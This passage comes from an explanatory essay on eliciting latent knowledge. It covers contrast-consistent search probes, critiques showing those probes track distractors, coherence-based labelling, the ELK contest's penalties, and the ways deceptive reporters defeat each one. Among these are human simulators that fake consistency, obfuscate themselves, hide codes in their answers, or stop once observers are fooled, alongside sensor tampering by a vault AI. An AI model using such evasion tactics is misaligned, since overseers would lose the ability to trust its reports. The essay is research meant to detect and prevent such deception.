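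Across ten datasets and five language models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one answer. A probe trained on the correct labels reached 83.7%. When the researchers began the prompt with a string of wrong answers, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of CCS on that model barely changed, going from 82.1% to 83.8%. These results looked promising at the time because they seemed to be a first case of reading what a model knew when its output was wrong.

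### Arbitrary features with a perfect loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss doesn't single out knowledge. For any yes-no feature of the questions, let *h* be 1 when a question has the feature and 0 when it doesn't. If *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*, the two numbers always add up to one and one of them is always zero. Both terms of the loss are then zero, which is as low as the loss can be, and the probe's answer to every question is *h*.

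Suppose we always ask whether the diamond in the SmartVault is on its pedestal, and we have three probes. One tracks the diamond, one tracks what the owner would believe, and one tracks whether the episode number is odd. Each cell gives *p*⁺ and *p*⁻.

| Episode | Diamond is there | Owner would believe it is there | Episode number is odd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 (safe) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 15 (open theft) | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
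| 16 (hidden theft) | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Average loss | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A second theorem covers probes that aren't perfect. Farquhar and colleagues first corrected the confidence term, which rewarded outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1. Their version squares the smallest of *p*⁺, *p*⁻, 1 − *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻. The fairly confident probe above, with outputs of 0.9 and 0.2, then has a loss of 0.02. If we replace each output with one minus itself, we get 0.1 and 0.8, which reverses the answer but leaves the loss at 0.02. We can do this for any subset of the questions. With 20 questions, there are 2²⁰ possible sets of answers, or just over a million, and for every one of them some probe has the same loss as the original.

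These theorems prove that the bad probes exist, but not that training will find them. CCS uses a linear probe, which may be unable to read from the activations whether an episode's number is odd. In practice, the method's result depends on which features are most prominent, and Farquhar and colleagues know of no reason why truth should be the most prominent.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Their experiments made other features stand out. In one, CCS probes had to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the activations of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The researchers added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%). Many of the probes, which differed only in their random starting values, instead identified the added word perfectly.

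Farquhar and colleagues then replaced the random words with an opinion. Each prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everybody copies and included her view that the review was positive or negative, again chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion, and their outputs depended little on the review. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may simply have been detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the one at the end of the prompt.

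That explanation doesn't fit a third experiment, in which Alice never gave an opinion on the text being classified. The prompt showed her sorting earlier texts by topic and deliberately mislabeling those about companies because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half the CCS probes gave the wrong answer she would have given, though they stayed accurate on other topics. Two simpler methods that also use no labels mostly avoided this mistake.

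One of those methods, principal component analysis (PCA), finds the direction along which the differences between the "Yes" and "No" activations vary most. It doesn't use the rule that probabilities should add up to one. Yet its answers agreed with CCS's more often than those of two independent methods with the same accuracy would. Much of CCS's success therefore seems to have come from pairing the two versions of each question, and little from the consistency term.

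A probe trained on correct labels worked well in all of these experiments, so information about the truth was available to the unsupervised methods, but they picked out something else.

Farquhar and colleagues recommend testing later methods with altered prompts, and measuring how well a method predicts features other than knowledge. Their own experiments provide the alterations:

- Add an irrelevant feature, such as a random word, and check whether the answers follow it.
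- Insert a character's opinion, either stated outright or implied by the character's earlier answers.
- Reword the instructions in a way that leaves the facts alone. Telling Chinchilla to interpret each question literally improved the probes' accuracy on a set of common misconceptions, though a detector of knowledge shouldn't need the advice.

A method can pass these tests and still be unsafe, but one that fails them is not reading knowledge.

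### Would more logic help?

CCS uses only one logical rule. A better method could add others, such as requiring "A and B" to be true exactly when A and B both are. These rules would exclude inconsistent labels for combined statements, but they wouldn't determine which of the basic statements are true. If 20 statements are logically independent, there are about a million ways to label them true or false, and each can be extended to their combinations without contradiction.

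Rules about the world, such as that a diamond can't be in two places, exclude more than logical consistency alone. But the human simulator also satisfies them, since its answers come from one person's coherent picture of the world. Farquhar and colleagues expect this problem to persist in more sophisticated methods, because the beliefs of any simulated person who reasons well will pass the same tests as the model's own. Burns replied that only a few features will look like truth and people could examine them one by one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because representing what many different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet.

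In logic, a sentence is true or false only under an interpretation, which assigns an object to each name and a relation to each verb or predicate. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some", is true under at least one interpretation. A reporter that is free to choose the interpretation can therefore defend almost any consistent story as a translation of the predictor.

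Suppose that, in the hidden theft, the predictor's latent state records that the stone is in the van, the recording is on the camera feed and the guard is in the lobby. The owner believes that the diamond is on the pedestal, that it isn't in the van, and that the guard isn't on the pedestal. If the reporter's dictionary defines "diamond" as the recording and "pedestal" as the camera feed, all three beliefs match the predictor's records, and the reporter can repeat them while following its dictionary.

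This dictionary would fail if the owner asked more questions. For example, the recording is a poor substitute for the diamond when the question is whether the diamond is hard. But the reporter could work out the owner's answers first and then build a new dictionary to fit them, provided the network has enough distinct parts for all the dictionary's terms to refer to. Sutter and colleagues' theorem about unrestricted maps raises the same worry about translations tested by making changes inside the network.

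So the reporter's answers must be true under the intended translation. Showing that they are consistent, or true under some translation, doesn't establish which translation is the intended one. One suggestion is to train reporters on interpretability researchers' explanations of small pieces of a network, then larger ones, and to record when each concept first appears during the predictor's training. This would at least make the reporter depend on how the predictor is built, but the reporter would also learn any mistakes that the researchers regularly make.

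### Consistency across many episodes

Besides comparing pairs of nearly identical episodes, Christiano and colleagues considered penalising reporters for suspicious patterns across many different inputs.

In one example, a robber will take the diamond unless the vault intervenes. The vault has a 1% chance of stopping the robber and usually a 1% chance of tampering with the sensors so that the diamond appears safe. Some plans repeatedly access one location in the computer's memory, which can corrupt the camera's data. The predictor accounts for this and puts the chance of tampering at 49% for those plans. The owner can see the memory access but doesn't realize it matters, so still puts the chance at 1%.

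This example uses 10,000 of those plans and assumes that tampering and stopping the robber are independent. The diamond appears safe in about half the videos. Whenever it does, the owner concludes that the vault either stopped the robber or tampered with the sensors. The two seem equally likely to the owner, who would find it a strange coincidence if both had happened. The table adds up the probabilities that each reporter would give.

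| Expected number of episodes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 4,900 | About 2,500 |
| Diamond safe | 100 | About 2,500 |
| Both | 49 | About 25 |
| Both, if the two were unrelated | 49 | About 620 |

The human simulator's answers almost never report both tampering and a safe diamond, although both could happen at once in the vault. This pattern comes from how a person would explain the footage. People could penalise the pattern without ever learning what the memory access does.

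Christiano and colleagues then gave the breaker's reply. A bad reporter can start with the human simulator's answers, look for pairs of facts whose correlation would give it away, and adjust its answers to counteract that correlation. To do this, it has to know where the owner's expectations about the footage are wrong. Running the whole predictor many times to find out would take a lot of computation, but a much smaller model could be enough. If the predictor is a trillion times the size of the owner's model of the world, a model twice the size of the owner's could reveal some of the owner's errors with almost no extra computation, so cheating might take less computation than honest translation.

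They suspect that a reporter can always cheat, though they describe their argument as far from watertight. If a reporter couldn't always cheat, consistency checks alone would be enough to determine the truth. In practice, people choose between consistent stories using other preferences, such as a preference for simple theories that have worked before. Still, some check might make honesty the easiest way to pass.

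The idea that most excited Christiano and colleagues was to ask why a reporter's answers are consistent. Suppose a reporter says that a diamond present at ten minutes is usually still there at eleven. An honest reporter's answers might be consistent because the predictor has one neuron for the diamond being there at ten minutes, another for it being there at eleven, and a strong connection between them. A human simulator's answers are consistent because it searches for a coherent story. This distinction is the right one for ELK, but they had no definition of a "reason" that a training method could use.

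### Labels that predict one another

Later work has made unsupervised methods much more accurate by adding something to logic. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced internal coherence maximization (ICM), which searches for a good set of true-or-false labels for a whole dataset. It scores a labelled dataset *D* by

*U*(*D*) = α × *P*(*D*) − *I*(*D*).

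*I*(*D*) counts logical contradictions between labels, and *P*(*D*) measures how well the labels predict one another. For each example in the dataset, the researchers show a pretrained model all the other labelled examples and take the logarithm of the probability it gives to the missing label. *P*(*D*) is the sum of these logarithms. The constant α sets the relative weight of *I*(*D*) and *P*(*D*). The search starts with eight random labels, then adds or revises one at a time, repairs any contradictions, and usually keeps the changes that raise the score. The researchers then train the model on the finished labels.

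One of the paper's examples has four statements: lying is more harmless than honesty, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of each. There are 16 ways to label them true or false. Logic requires each statement to have the opposite label from its reverse, which leaves four. Logical consistency doesn't distinguish between these four, but mutual predictability favours the labelling in which honesty and correct code are more harmless, because the model already associates both with being harmless.

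| Task | ICM | CCS | Training on supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking answers to maths problems | 77.0% | 67.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 90.9% | 63.0% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 53.0% | 65.5% (crowdworkers' labels) |

Wen and colleagues also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with production-quality human labels. It did better on chat and safety but worse on maths and code.

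The result on misconceptions is encouraging, because a method that adopted popular beliefs would do badly there. But people have publicly corrected many popular myths, so a pretrained model may well have been trained on the corrections. In another test, which involved guessing whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post, ICM was right about 80% of the time and human annotators 60%. The annotators' labels were perfectly consistent with one another, so no check based on logic alone would have caught their mistakes.

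Removing the logical rules from ICM made only a moderate difference on the misconceptions. On the task of comparing replies, the search without them almost always collapsed into giving every example the same label. Identical labels are easy to predict from one another but useless. The rules are therefore a valuable safeguard, but Wen and colleagues attribute most of ICM's success to mutual predictability.

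*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why this works. It defines coherence as the joint likelihood of a model's behaviours, and shows that optimizing for it amounts to preferring answers with a short description according to the pretrained model. This preference is sensible when labels are scarce, because pretraining draws on so much data. But it also has a drawback for ELK, because what people commonly believe may have a short description too.

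Much of the improvement must come simply from showing the model what kind of task it faces. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that showing models a few examples with random labels closed between 53% and 93% of the performance gap between using no examples and using many correctly labelled ones. When they increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, correct labels helped more than unsupervised methods did, probably because larger training runs teach the model something new.

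### When something else stands out more

ICM can find only concepts that are already prominent in the model. Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and used ICM to pick the better poem in each pair. ICM had no way to discover the preference, so it did no better than guessing. This failure is harmless, but finding the wrong concept is more dangerous.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They used CCS, PCA and a relative of ICM that takes less compute, in which a model repeatedly relabels examples using its own earlier answers. They also trained a probe on easy questions with known answers, about which of two numbers is larger, and applied it to harder questions.

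Adding a character who agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, chosen at random, lowered most methods' accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than five. For statements by politicians and other public figures, the task was to judge factual accuracy, but every method except some combinations of PCA probes gave answers that followed political leaning more closely.

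The methods also struggled when failures were rare. The researchers trained them on computer commands that were 99% or 100% safe, then measured how often they ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one. Guessing would score 0.5. No method that learned from these commands scored above 0.75. The probe trained on easy number questions reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model, but only 0.67 with a smaller one. The effect varied by task, and on the maths problems, training only on wrong solutions did not hurt CCS's performance.

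The methods were about as confident about political value judgements as about arithmetic, so their confidence was a poor guide to what the model could know. Combining several probes, or mixing unsupervised training with easy labelled questions, helped only in some cases.

Canavan and colleagues did not run ICM, so it is uncertain whether ICM resists these problems. But Shrivastava and colleagues expect that simple unsupervised methods may fail where people hold a prominent, consistent and false belief. A hidden theft gives the SmartVault's owner that kind of belief, and hidden thefts may also be rare among the plans. The owner has no correct labels for these thefts, so an unsupervised reporter could miss every one without any sign of failure.

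## Can penalties on how the reporter works rule out the wrong one?

Two reporters can give the same answers and still arrive at them by very different computations. Instead of adding more checks on the answers, Christiano and colleagues consider training the reporter to have the right kind of computation. They add a penalty to its loss:

total loss = errors on labelled questions + λ × penalty,

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. If people label every training question correctly, the direct translator and the human simulator both make no errors, so the penalty alone decides between them. The designer has to find something measurable that is lower for the direct translator, however the predictor works.

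The Alignment Research Center's contest was largely a search for such penalties. *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a training method that survived every counterexample published so far. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports $70,000 in awards from the first 30 proposals, which came from 25 people. From all 197 proposals, the center chose 32 for prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 for honorable mentions of $1,000 each, which brought the total to $274,000. The center found a counterexample to every family of proposals it described, though for prize-winning proposals it generally had to assume something new about the world to do so.

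### Smaller and faster reporters

The simplest penalty is on complexity, for example the sum of the squares of the reporter's weights. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how a person thinks about the world, while a direct translator only has to record where the predictor represents each human concept, which seems much less complex. Training a separate reporter for a single question, such as where the diamond is, should widen this difference in complexity, because the translator then needs only one or two concepts while the simulator still needs most of the person's model.

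A penalty on size can fail because the simulator's size depends only on the person, while the translator's size also depends on the predictor. Christiano and colleagues show this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that updates in steps by fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell. The people see only the number of live cells in each block of a million, and they think in terms of a few kinds of object, such as one that drifts diagonally. To find one of these objects, the translator needs its exact pattern of cells. The simulator needs only the people's rules about how such objects behave, and these rules grow more slowly than the patterns do.

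Suppose the simulator takes a million bits to describe, there are five kinds of object, and the translator needs one bit for every cell in their patterns. If each pattern has 1,000 cells, the translator takes 5,000 bits and the penalty selects it. If each has a million cells, the translator takes five million bits and the penalty selects the simulator. Asking about only one kind of object raises the pattern size at which the penalty fails, but that object's pattern could be larger than that. Christiano and colleagues accept that the physical world has finite complexity, so the gap can't grow without limit.

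A penalty on computation time has a better chance. To answer even one question, the simulator must reason backwards from the footage to what a person would think caused it. The predictor has already inferred its own account of what caused the footage, so the translator can look up the result. But if the predictor's Bayes net has ten trillion nodes and an answer depends on 1% of them, the translator must read 100 billion values. A simulator that can reason through the person's much smaller net in a billion steps would be a hundred times faster.

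Whether the simulator can do that depends on the training questions. Working out a message from its encrypted form is prohibitively hard, for example, but probably for the translator as well. The penalty works only if the questions are hard to answer from the footage and easy for a reporter that can read what happened. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that such a dataset exists, and they left finding one as an open line of research. They would accept a dataset on which the fastest reporter used direct translation as just one of its steps, because they think the hardest part is finding any task that requires direct translation.

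### The thief who fakes the camera first

Another penalty depends on which of the predictor's values the reporter uses. The predictor computes the predicted footage last, and a reporter that needs the footage is probably checking what people will see. An honest reporter can use earlier values. If a robber puts up a fake screen and takes the diamond, and the screen rips long afterwards, the direct translator can answer that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has computed the theft, but the human simulator can't answer until the predictor has computed whether the screen rips.

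The penalty therefore counts all the computation needed to produce the values the reporter reads, plus the reporter's own computation. If the reporter's own computation weren't counted, a reporter could read only the predictor's inputs and redo the rest itself without any penalty.

This excludes a simulator that waits for the finished video, but it also rewards any reporter that can stop sooner. Suppose the predictor works through an episode in order, uses one unit of computation per minute of the episode, and needs 60 minutes of it to settle whether the diamond is safe. In 100 of 10,000 training episodes, an unnoticed fault in minute 10 permanently freezes the camera's picture, but the diamond is safe anyway. People see the diamond in the picture and correctly label these episodes "yes".

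A direct translator uses 60 units in every episode. Another reporter translates honestly in most episodes but also looks for early proof that a person will end up believing the diamond is there. If it finds proof, it answers "yes" and stops. It uses 10 units in each of the 100 frozen episodes and 60 in each of the others, for an average of 59.5. Even if looking for proof adds 0.1 units per episode, the average is 59.6. This reporter makes no errors in training and has the lower penalty, so training selects it.

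Now a skilled robber fakes the feed in minute 10, planning to take the diamond only if nobody will ever find out, and decides in minute 40 to go ahead. In minute 10, the predictor can't yet determine whether there will be a theft, but it can already predict that nobody watching will believe there was one. The reporter answers "yes" and stops in minute 10, before the robber has decided. The vault itself could also fake the feed, and a search for plans that get a "yes" from this reporter would favour plans in which it does.

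### Reading less of the predictor

Several contest entrants proposed penalizing a reporter for how many of the predictor's values it reads, or for reading values from which another model could reconstruct the footage. If the reporter can choose which values to read in each episode, the thief example is a counterexample to these proposals too, since the reporter may need only a few values to work out what people will believe but many more to work out what is true. Making it read the same values in every episode prevents this, but could leave an honest reporter with nothing useful to read, because a predictor may not store each fact in a fixed place.

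A different idea was to give each of many reporters a random selection of values, hoping that some selections would allow translation but not simulation. This fails if simulation needs far fewer values than translation. Suppose translation needs 10,000 particular values, simulation needs 10 others, and each selection keeps any given value with probability 0.9999. About 37% of the selections then allow translation, and 999 in 1,000 of those also allow simulation. Dropping more values would rule out simulation more often, but almost no selection would then allow translation.

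Entrants also suggested giving the reporter only a compressed version of the predictor's state, with enough information to answer a set of questions but too little to reconstruct the footage. However, the compressor can run a human simulator and store only the simulated person's conclusions. For 20 yes-or-no questions, that takes at most 20 bits, which is too little to reconstruct a video. An honest compressor might keep facts that mean nothing to people, so the dishonest compressor's output can be shorter.

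This counterexample is less certain than the others. The most direct way to find the best encoding involves listing every possible world, and the Alignment Research Center wasn't sure that a practical version exists. It thought compression does make a bad reporter's job harder, and expected the best compressor to translate honestly in some places and imitate people in others.

### Reporters that fit only one predictor

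A direct translator is specific to one predictor. It might determine whether a diamond is present by checking whether node 38 equals node 187, and it would produce nonsense if those nodes meant something else. A human simulator only needs to find the predicted video, so it would work with any predictor that represents video in the same way. Christiano and colleagues therefore considered penalizing a reporter for its complexity plus the logarithm of the number of predictors it works with. They counted a reporter as working with a predictor if people find its answers plausible given the predicted video.

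The logarithm counts the extra bits needed to identify the predictor once we know the reporter. If a reporter works with only eight predictors, three more bits identify which one we have. A detailed dictionary takes many bits to specify, but those bits also describe much of the predictor.

A bad reporter can get the same credit by memorizing the predictor. Before each answer, it checks a few of the predictor's values against its memorized copy, gives nonsense if they don't match, and simulates a person if they do. This reporter takes about *S* + *P* bits to describe, where *S* is the number of bits needed for the simulator and *P* the number for the predictor. If the translator takes at least *T* bits, it can beat the memorizing reporter only if *T* is less than about *S* + *P*.

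In the Game of Life, the predictor's rules might fit in 1,000 bits however large the grid is. With the earlier figures for large patterns, the translator takes at least 5,000,000 bits to describe and the memorizing reporter takes 1,001,000. If the predictor took 10,000,000 bits, the memorizing reporter would take 11,000,000 and the translator could be shorter.

A real predictor would have to encode short physical laws and also which starting conditions are likely, including people and their psychology. That makes *P* larger, which seems to help the translator. But a human simulator describes the human part of the predictor just as well as a translator does, so Christiano and colleagues doubt that the increase makes up the difference, though they don't consider the question completely settled.

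### The scrambled simulator

Recognizing the human simulator directly might seem easier, since it must contain a model of a person. Contest entrants proposed training another model to predict people's behaviour from the reporter's activations, or measuring how much the reporter would have to change to predict people well. To distinguish predicting people from answering correctly, the test could use questions people are unsure about and ask how unsure they would be.

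The counterexample uses obfuscation, a technique from cryptography that rewrites a program so that it gives the same outputs but its inner workings are useless to anyone who inspects them. In 2022, many researchers thought that a very strong version, indistinguishability obfuscation, was possible, and the Alignment Research Center believed that much simpler scrambling would defeat the contest proposals. Recovering the model of a person from a scrambled simulator could be harder than training a new one from scratch. Obfuscation also defeats a penalty on reporters that are easy to adapt to many predictors.

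The center argued that the penalty itself creates an incentive to scramble a network like this. It gave no evidence that ordinary training would do so. If simulation takes much less computation than translation, a scrambled simulator can still take less than a translator, and it scores better than an unscrambled simulator.

### Answers that help another AI

One attempt to exclude the random-seed reporter was to reward answers that help a second AI with a task such as guessing the predictor's activations. This approach is most plausible when the second AI has limited computing power, because it then couldn't work backwards from a random-looking story to the state that produced it.

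This approach is again weak because a reporter can pass information in code. *ELK sub note taking in internal rollouts* proposed a reporter that had to be useful to its own AI, and the entrant agreed that such coding was the proposal's biggest flaw. Short answers and consistency checks make codes much harder to use, but the reporter can still choose between some plausible stories. When the footage could be fake, many details are left open, including whether anyone has tampered with the camera, and the reporter may answer that question in whichever way conveys the most information.

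Another version makes the predictor hand part of its reasoning to a helper AI that thinks like a person. The predictor is supposed to need an honest description of the situation to get useful help. But it could describe a made-up room where a computer runs a calculation the predictor needs, and make everything in the story depend on the computer's output. The helper would then spend its time on the calculation, and its picture of the world would have almost nothing to do with the vault.

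Researchers have since built systems that use a similar reward. In a natural language autoencoder, one language model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training increases the cosine similarity between the original and rebuilt activations. According to Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, the descriptions become more informative as the reconstruction improves. But a good reconstruction doesn't establish that a description is true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that developers validate released systems using the same measure they train them on.

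*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore tests what the reconstruction depends on by reversing a claim in the description and measuring how much worse the reconstruction gets. A false claim can still pass this test, because in one case the paper describes, the reconstruction depends on the claim's wording even though its content is false. The paper also compares the original reconstructor with an independent one, which should do worse if the trained pair share a private code. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) checks descriptions against facts that researchers already know, such as the native language of an essay's writer. The SmartVault's owner would have no such facts to check against if a theft were hidden.

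### Small changes

Sam Marks won the largest award in the contest's first round, $20,000, for proposing to penalize sudden changes in the reporter's answers. Suppose a robber takes one second to raise a fake screen in front of the camera, then repeats the attempt, taking half as long each time. The tenth attempt takes about two thousandths of a second, so the screen goes up between two frames. Events in the room are almost the same as in the ninth attempt, so the direct translator gives nearly the same answers, but the human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe" because the video no longer shows the screen going up.

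To use this, a training method needs to measure how much the world has changed. The obvious measure is how much the predictor's activations have changed, but this could fail if the predictor stores what it knows as sentences. Adding "not" to a sentence barely alters the stored text but reverses its meaning, so an honest translation would have to change sharply. Forcing the predictor to use a smoother representation may not help, because small differences in the world can quickly lead to large ones. For example, a tiny difference in a ball's momentum can decide whether it clears an edge, and so where it is a few seconds later.

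A related proposal applies the idea to training. It would train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors, rather than one reporter for a powerful predictor, and penalize the difference between each reporter and the next. Translation may be the easiest method for the weakest predictor. Small updates might then be enough to keep later reporters honest, while a switch to simulation would require adding a whole model of a person at once. Many machine learning researchers similarly hope that a system that is honest early in training will stay honest.

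The difficulty comes when a predictor learns a new way to predict. In the Game of Life, it might first track moving objects and later start tracking individual cells, initially giving the new method only 1% of the weight in its forecasts. The predictor has changed gradually, but an honest reporter suddenly needs a second way to translate what the predictor represents. If that takes five million bits and a human simulator takes one million, the smaller update is to simulate a person whenever the predictor uses cells. The reporter would then be honest about some facts and not others, depending on how the predictor represented them.

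| What the penalty discourages | Wrong reporter excluded | Wrong reporter admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | A simulator larger than the dictionary | A simulator smaller than the dictionary for a huge predictor |
| Computation time | One that needs hard inference in training | One that needs only easy inference in training |
| Reading late values | One that waits for the finished footage | One that stops once people's belief is settled |
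| Reading many values | One that needs more values than translation does | One that can predict belief from fewer |
| Keeping too much after compression | One that needs the full footage | One that stores people's conclusions |
| Working with many predictors | A plain simulator | A simulator that has memorized a simple predictor |
| Containing a usable model of people | A plain simulator | A scrambled simulator |
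| Being useless to a second AI | One that passes on too little information | One that hides a code in plausible stories |
| Sudden changes in answers | One that jumps when tampering becomes invisible | One that jumps less than an honest reading of a jumpy predictor |
| Large updates between reporters | One that abandons translation all at once | One that simulates people only for new ways of predicting |

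### Is simulation really cheaper?

Most of these counterexamples assume that simulating a person is simpler and faster than translating the predictor. The Alignment Research Center wrote this assumption into the contest rules. Entrants had to suppose that the predictor could be arbitrarily large, that translating a single human concept could involve a fixed share of it, and that reasoning in the person's model was easy enough to match the translator's answers. If the gap is large enough, a simulator can memorize, scramble itself or run extra checks and still be simpler and faster than a translator. The thief counterexample adds an assumption about timing, that the predictor can sometimes compute what people will believe before it computes what is true.

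The simpler alternative to translation need not resemble a person, either. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* treats the human simulator as one example of a reporter that works out answers for itself from the predictor's inputs because translation is too complicated. A penalty aimed at human-like reasoning could miss other reporters of this kind.

This assumption could fail in several ways. A small predictor, or one that uses mostly human concepts, might need only a short dictionary. Answering the training questions might require inferences that a simulator can't make quickly. The "person" in these arguments also has help from AI systems, which may have had help from others. The Alignment Research Center allowed that a simulator of this whole arrangement might be too slow or too complex, or might even be right about everything. Someone would still have to show that the extra time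 or complexity affects the answers in the training data, since a faster or simpler simulation might be good enough there.

A predictor that forecasts what people do must already contain a model of them. A reporter that reuses this model doesn't have to build much of the simulator itself. Christiano and colleagues think this will often happen, but they don't rely on it, because a simulator built from scratch can also incur the smaller penalty.

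Nobody measured these penalties in a large trained network for the contest. The counterexamples refute any claim that one of these penalties always works, but they don't show how often it would work in practice.

### The penalties that still looked promising

Of the penalties described here, Christiano and colleagues were particularly optimistic about combining those on late values and computation time with checks for consistency across many episodes, although they were more excited about asking why a reporter's answers are consistent. They saw a less than 50% chance that they could improve the combination enough to make a typical bad reporter contain a direct translator. The reporter that the thief fools is already close to containing one, since it translates honestly until it finds a shortcut.

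Someone who knew all the shortcuts could train a translator to score well alongside them and then remove the shortcuts, but in general nobody will know them in advance. Christiano and colleagues suggest asking people, with AI help, to play the reporter's part, while training finds the information that lets them score best. That information might include both the dictionary and the shortcuts, and people could then answer honestly using only the dictionary. This requires the information to be in a form people can use, which may be less efficient than letting a network use it directly.

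Christiano and colleagues also considered shortening the dictionary. A reporter for a predictor that models the world in terms of quarks might not have to specify the pattern that makes up a diamond. It could search for a pattern that is rare, hard and sparkly and occurs in the earth's mantle, since a few such facts may be enough to pick out diamonds. The search would have to exclude patterns that merely track what people *think* is a diamond, and they weren't sure that any simple restriction could exclude them.

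An owner who had to protect a real vault at short notice could train many reporters with different data and different mixtures of penalties, and reject any plan if even one reported tampering. Only one reporter has to report the tampering, so a penalty that accidentally favours simulators does less damage. This rule causes more false alarms. If 20 reporters each raised a false alarm on 1% of safe plans, independently of one another, the owner would reject about 18% of safe plans. The rule also stops working if training rewards reporters for alarming answers or for disagreeing with each other.

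Christiano and colleagues thought this might be enough for a predictor that simply reasons in unfamiliar concepts. They expected it would almost certainly fail for large models that learn to run their own searches or training processes, because each of those processes could acquire knowledge that needs its own reporter.

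## Can correct feedback during training guarantee honesty?

Developers need penalties only because the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers in training. If developers could add questions that only the direct translator answers correctly, ordinary training would favour honesty. To add such questions, they would need correct labels for episodes that deceive people.

### Labels from better-informed people

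A trusted operator who plans the tampering can supply some of these labels, but in the builder-breaker game, training on them did not rule out a reporter that imitated a more careful observer. According to Christiano and colleagues, this reporter fails to detect an operator's trick only when the predictor also fails to detect it, and in those cases the direct translator gets the label wrong too.

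AI assistants could teach the operator new physics to use in staged thefts. Christiano and colleagues generously assume that these assistants are honest and good at research. Even then, a reporter that imitates people who have learned the new physics gets every label right but will miss any attack that relies on something the assistants couldn't explain within the limit on training computation.

A more speculative method, imitative generalization, searches directly for the change to people's model of the world that would let them predict the footage best. People then use the improved model to label episodes. Their understanding could catch up with the predictor's this way, but the best model might not include the concepts of diamonds or robbers, and then people couldn't use it to label anything except the footage.

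Labels could also come from a simulated vault, where a programmer can look up where the diamond is. The Alignment Research Center doubted that anyone could build enough realistic simulations. If developers train on a mixture of simulated and real episodes, a reporter can translate honestly in the simulation and give the answers a person would give everywhere else.

### Extra sensors and experiments

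Several researchers have suggested giving people more evidence before they label an episode, for example by installing sensors that the predictor was never trained to forecast and showing people the readings. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes how these suggestions could fail. A reporter may be able to work out which sensors exist, predict all their readings, and answer with what a person would conclude from them. This may take little more computation than simulating a person who sees one camera.

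A more ambitious version trains a model to predict a sensor's reading from a description of the sensor, so that people can get predicted readings from thousands of sensors nobody has built. In training, every description belongs to a real sensor. If the model can tell that a described sensor doesn't exist, it may predict what the dataset would contain if somebody had entered that description, perhaps by mistake. Even if it predicts what the sensor would read if it existed, the prediction might not help. If the vault's system finds and corrupts every sensor, it would have corrupted this one too, and the correct prediction is the corrupted reading.

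An AI could instead propose experiments, such as building an X-ray machine to check whether the vault is empty. No experiment will work if the tampering has also reached the instruments. The proposed experiment might also involve tampering, and so produce suspicious evidence when the vault is safe.

The owner could try to allow for this by trusting only short experiments, assuming that exposing old tampering takes less time than creating new tampering. Suppose that a theft hidden in 10*N* + 100 steps takes *N* steps to expose. A theft hidden in 200 steps then takes only 10 to expose. One hidden in 2,100 steps takes 200, while creating suspicious evidence in an untouched vault takes only about 100, so the vault would look safer after this theft than if nothing had been stolen.

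### The weather reporter

Each of these methods gives developers better labels but still leaves a reporter that predicts the labels by imitating whoever produces them. Friedl and colleagues prove a general result about this problem using causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with two extra kinds of node. A decision node stands for a choice the agent makes, and a utility node for the reward it receives. Arrows into a decision node show what the agent can see when it chooses.

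Their main example is an AI that answers questions about the weather. It receives a question and a report of the temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and its decision is the answer. Sunshine affects all three measurements but isn't measured. Anything the AI can see when it answers is observable to it, and everything else is latent. The developers see only the same report, so sunshine is latent for them too. They can't directly reward correct answers about it, and the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the reward.

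Whether a variable is latent depends on the observer. Astronomers inferred Neptune's position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, so the planet was latent for them until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. In ELK, the variables of interest are latent for the people asking the questions, whether or not the agent can observe them.

Friedl and colleagues call an agent robustly capable if it earns the highest possible expected reward after any change in conditions. For example, the reports might start coming from a hotter country, or the wind gauge might jam and always read zero. If its reward depends on the real wind, a robustly capable agent that learns of the jam will stop repeating the gauge's reading and estimate the wind from the other measurements.

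They can then define truthfulness and honesty exactly. Let *Y* be the variable in question and *y* the agent's answer. The answer is truthful if *Y* = *y*. It is honest if, for every other possible value *y*′,

*P*ₐ(*Y* = *y* | what the agent observes) ≥ *P*ₐ(*Y* = *y*′ | what the agent observes),

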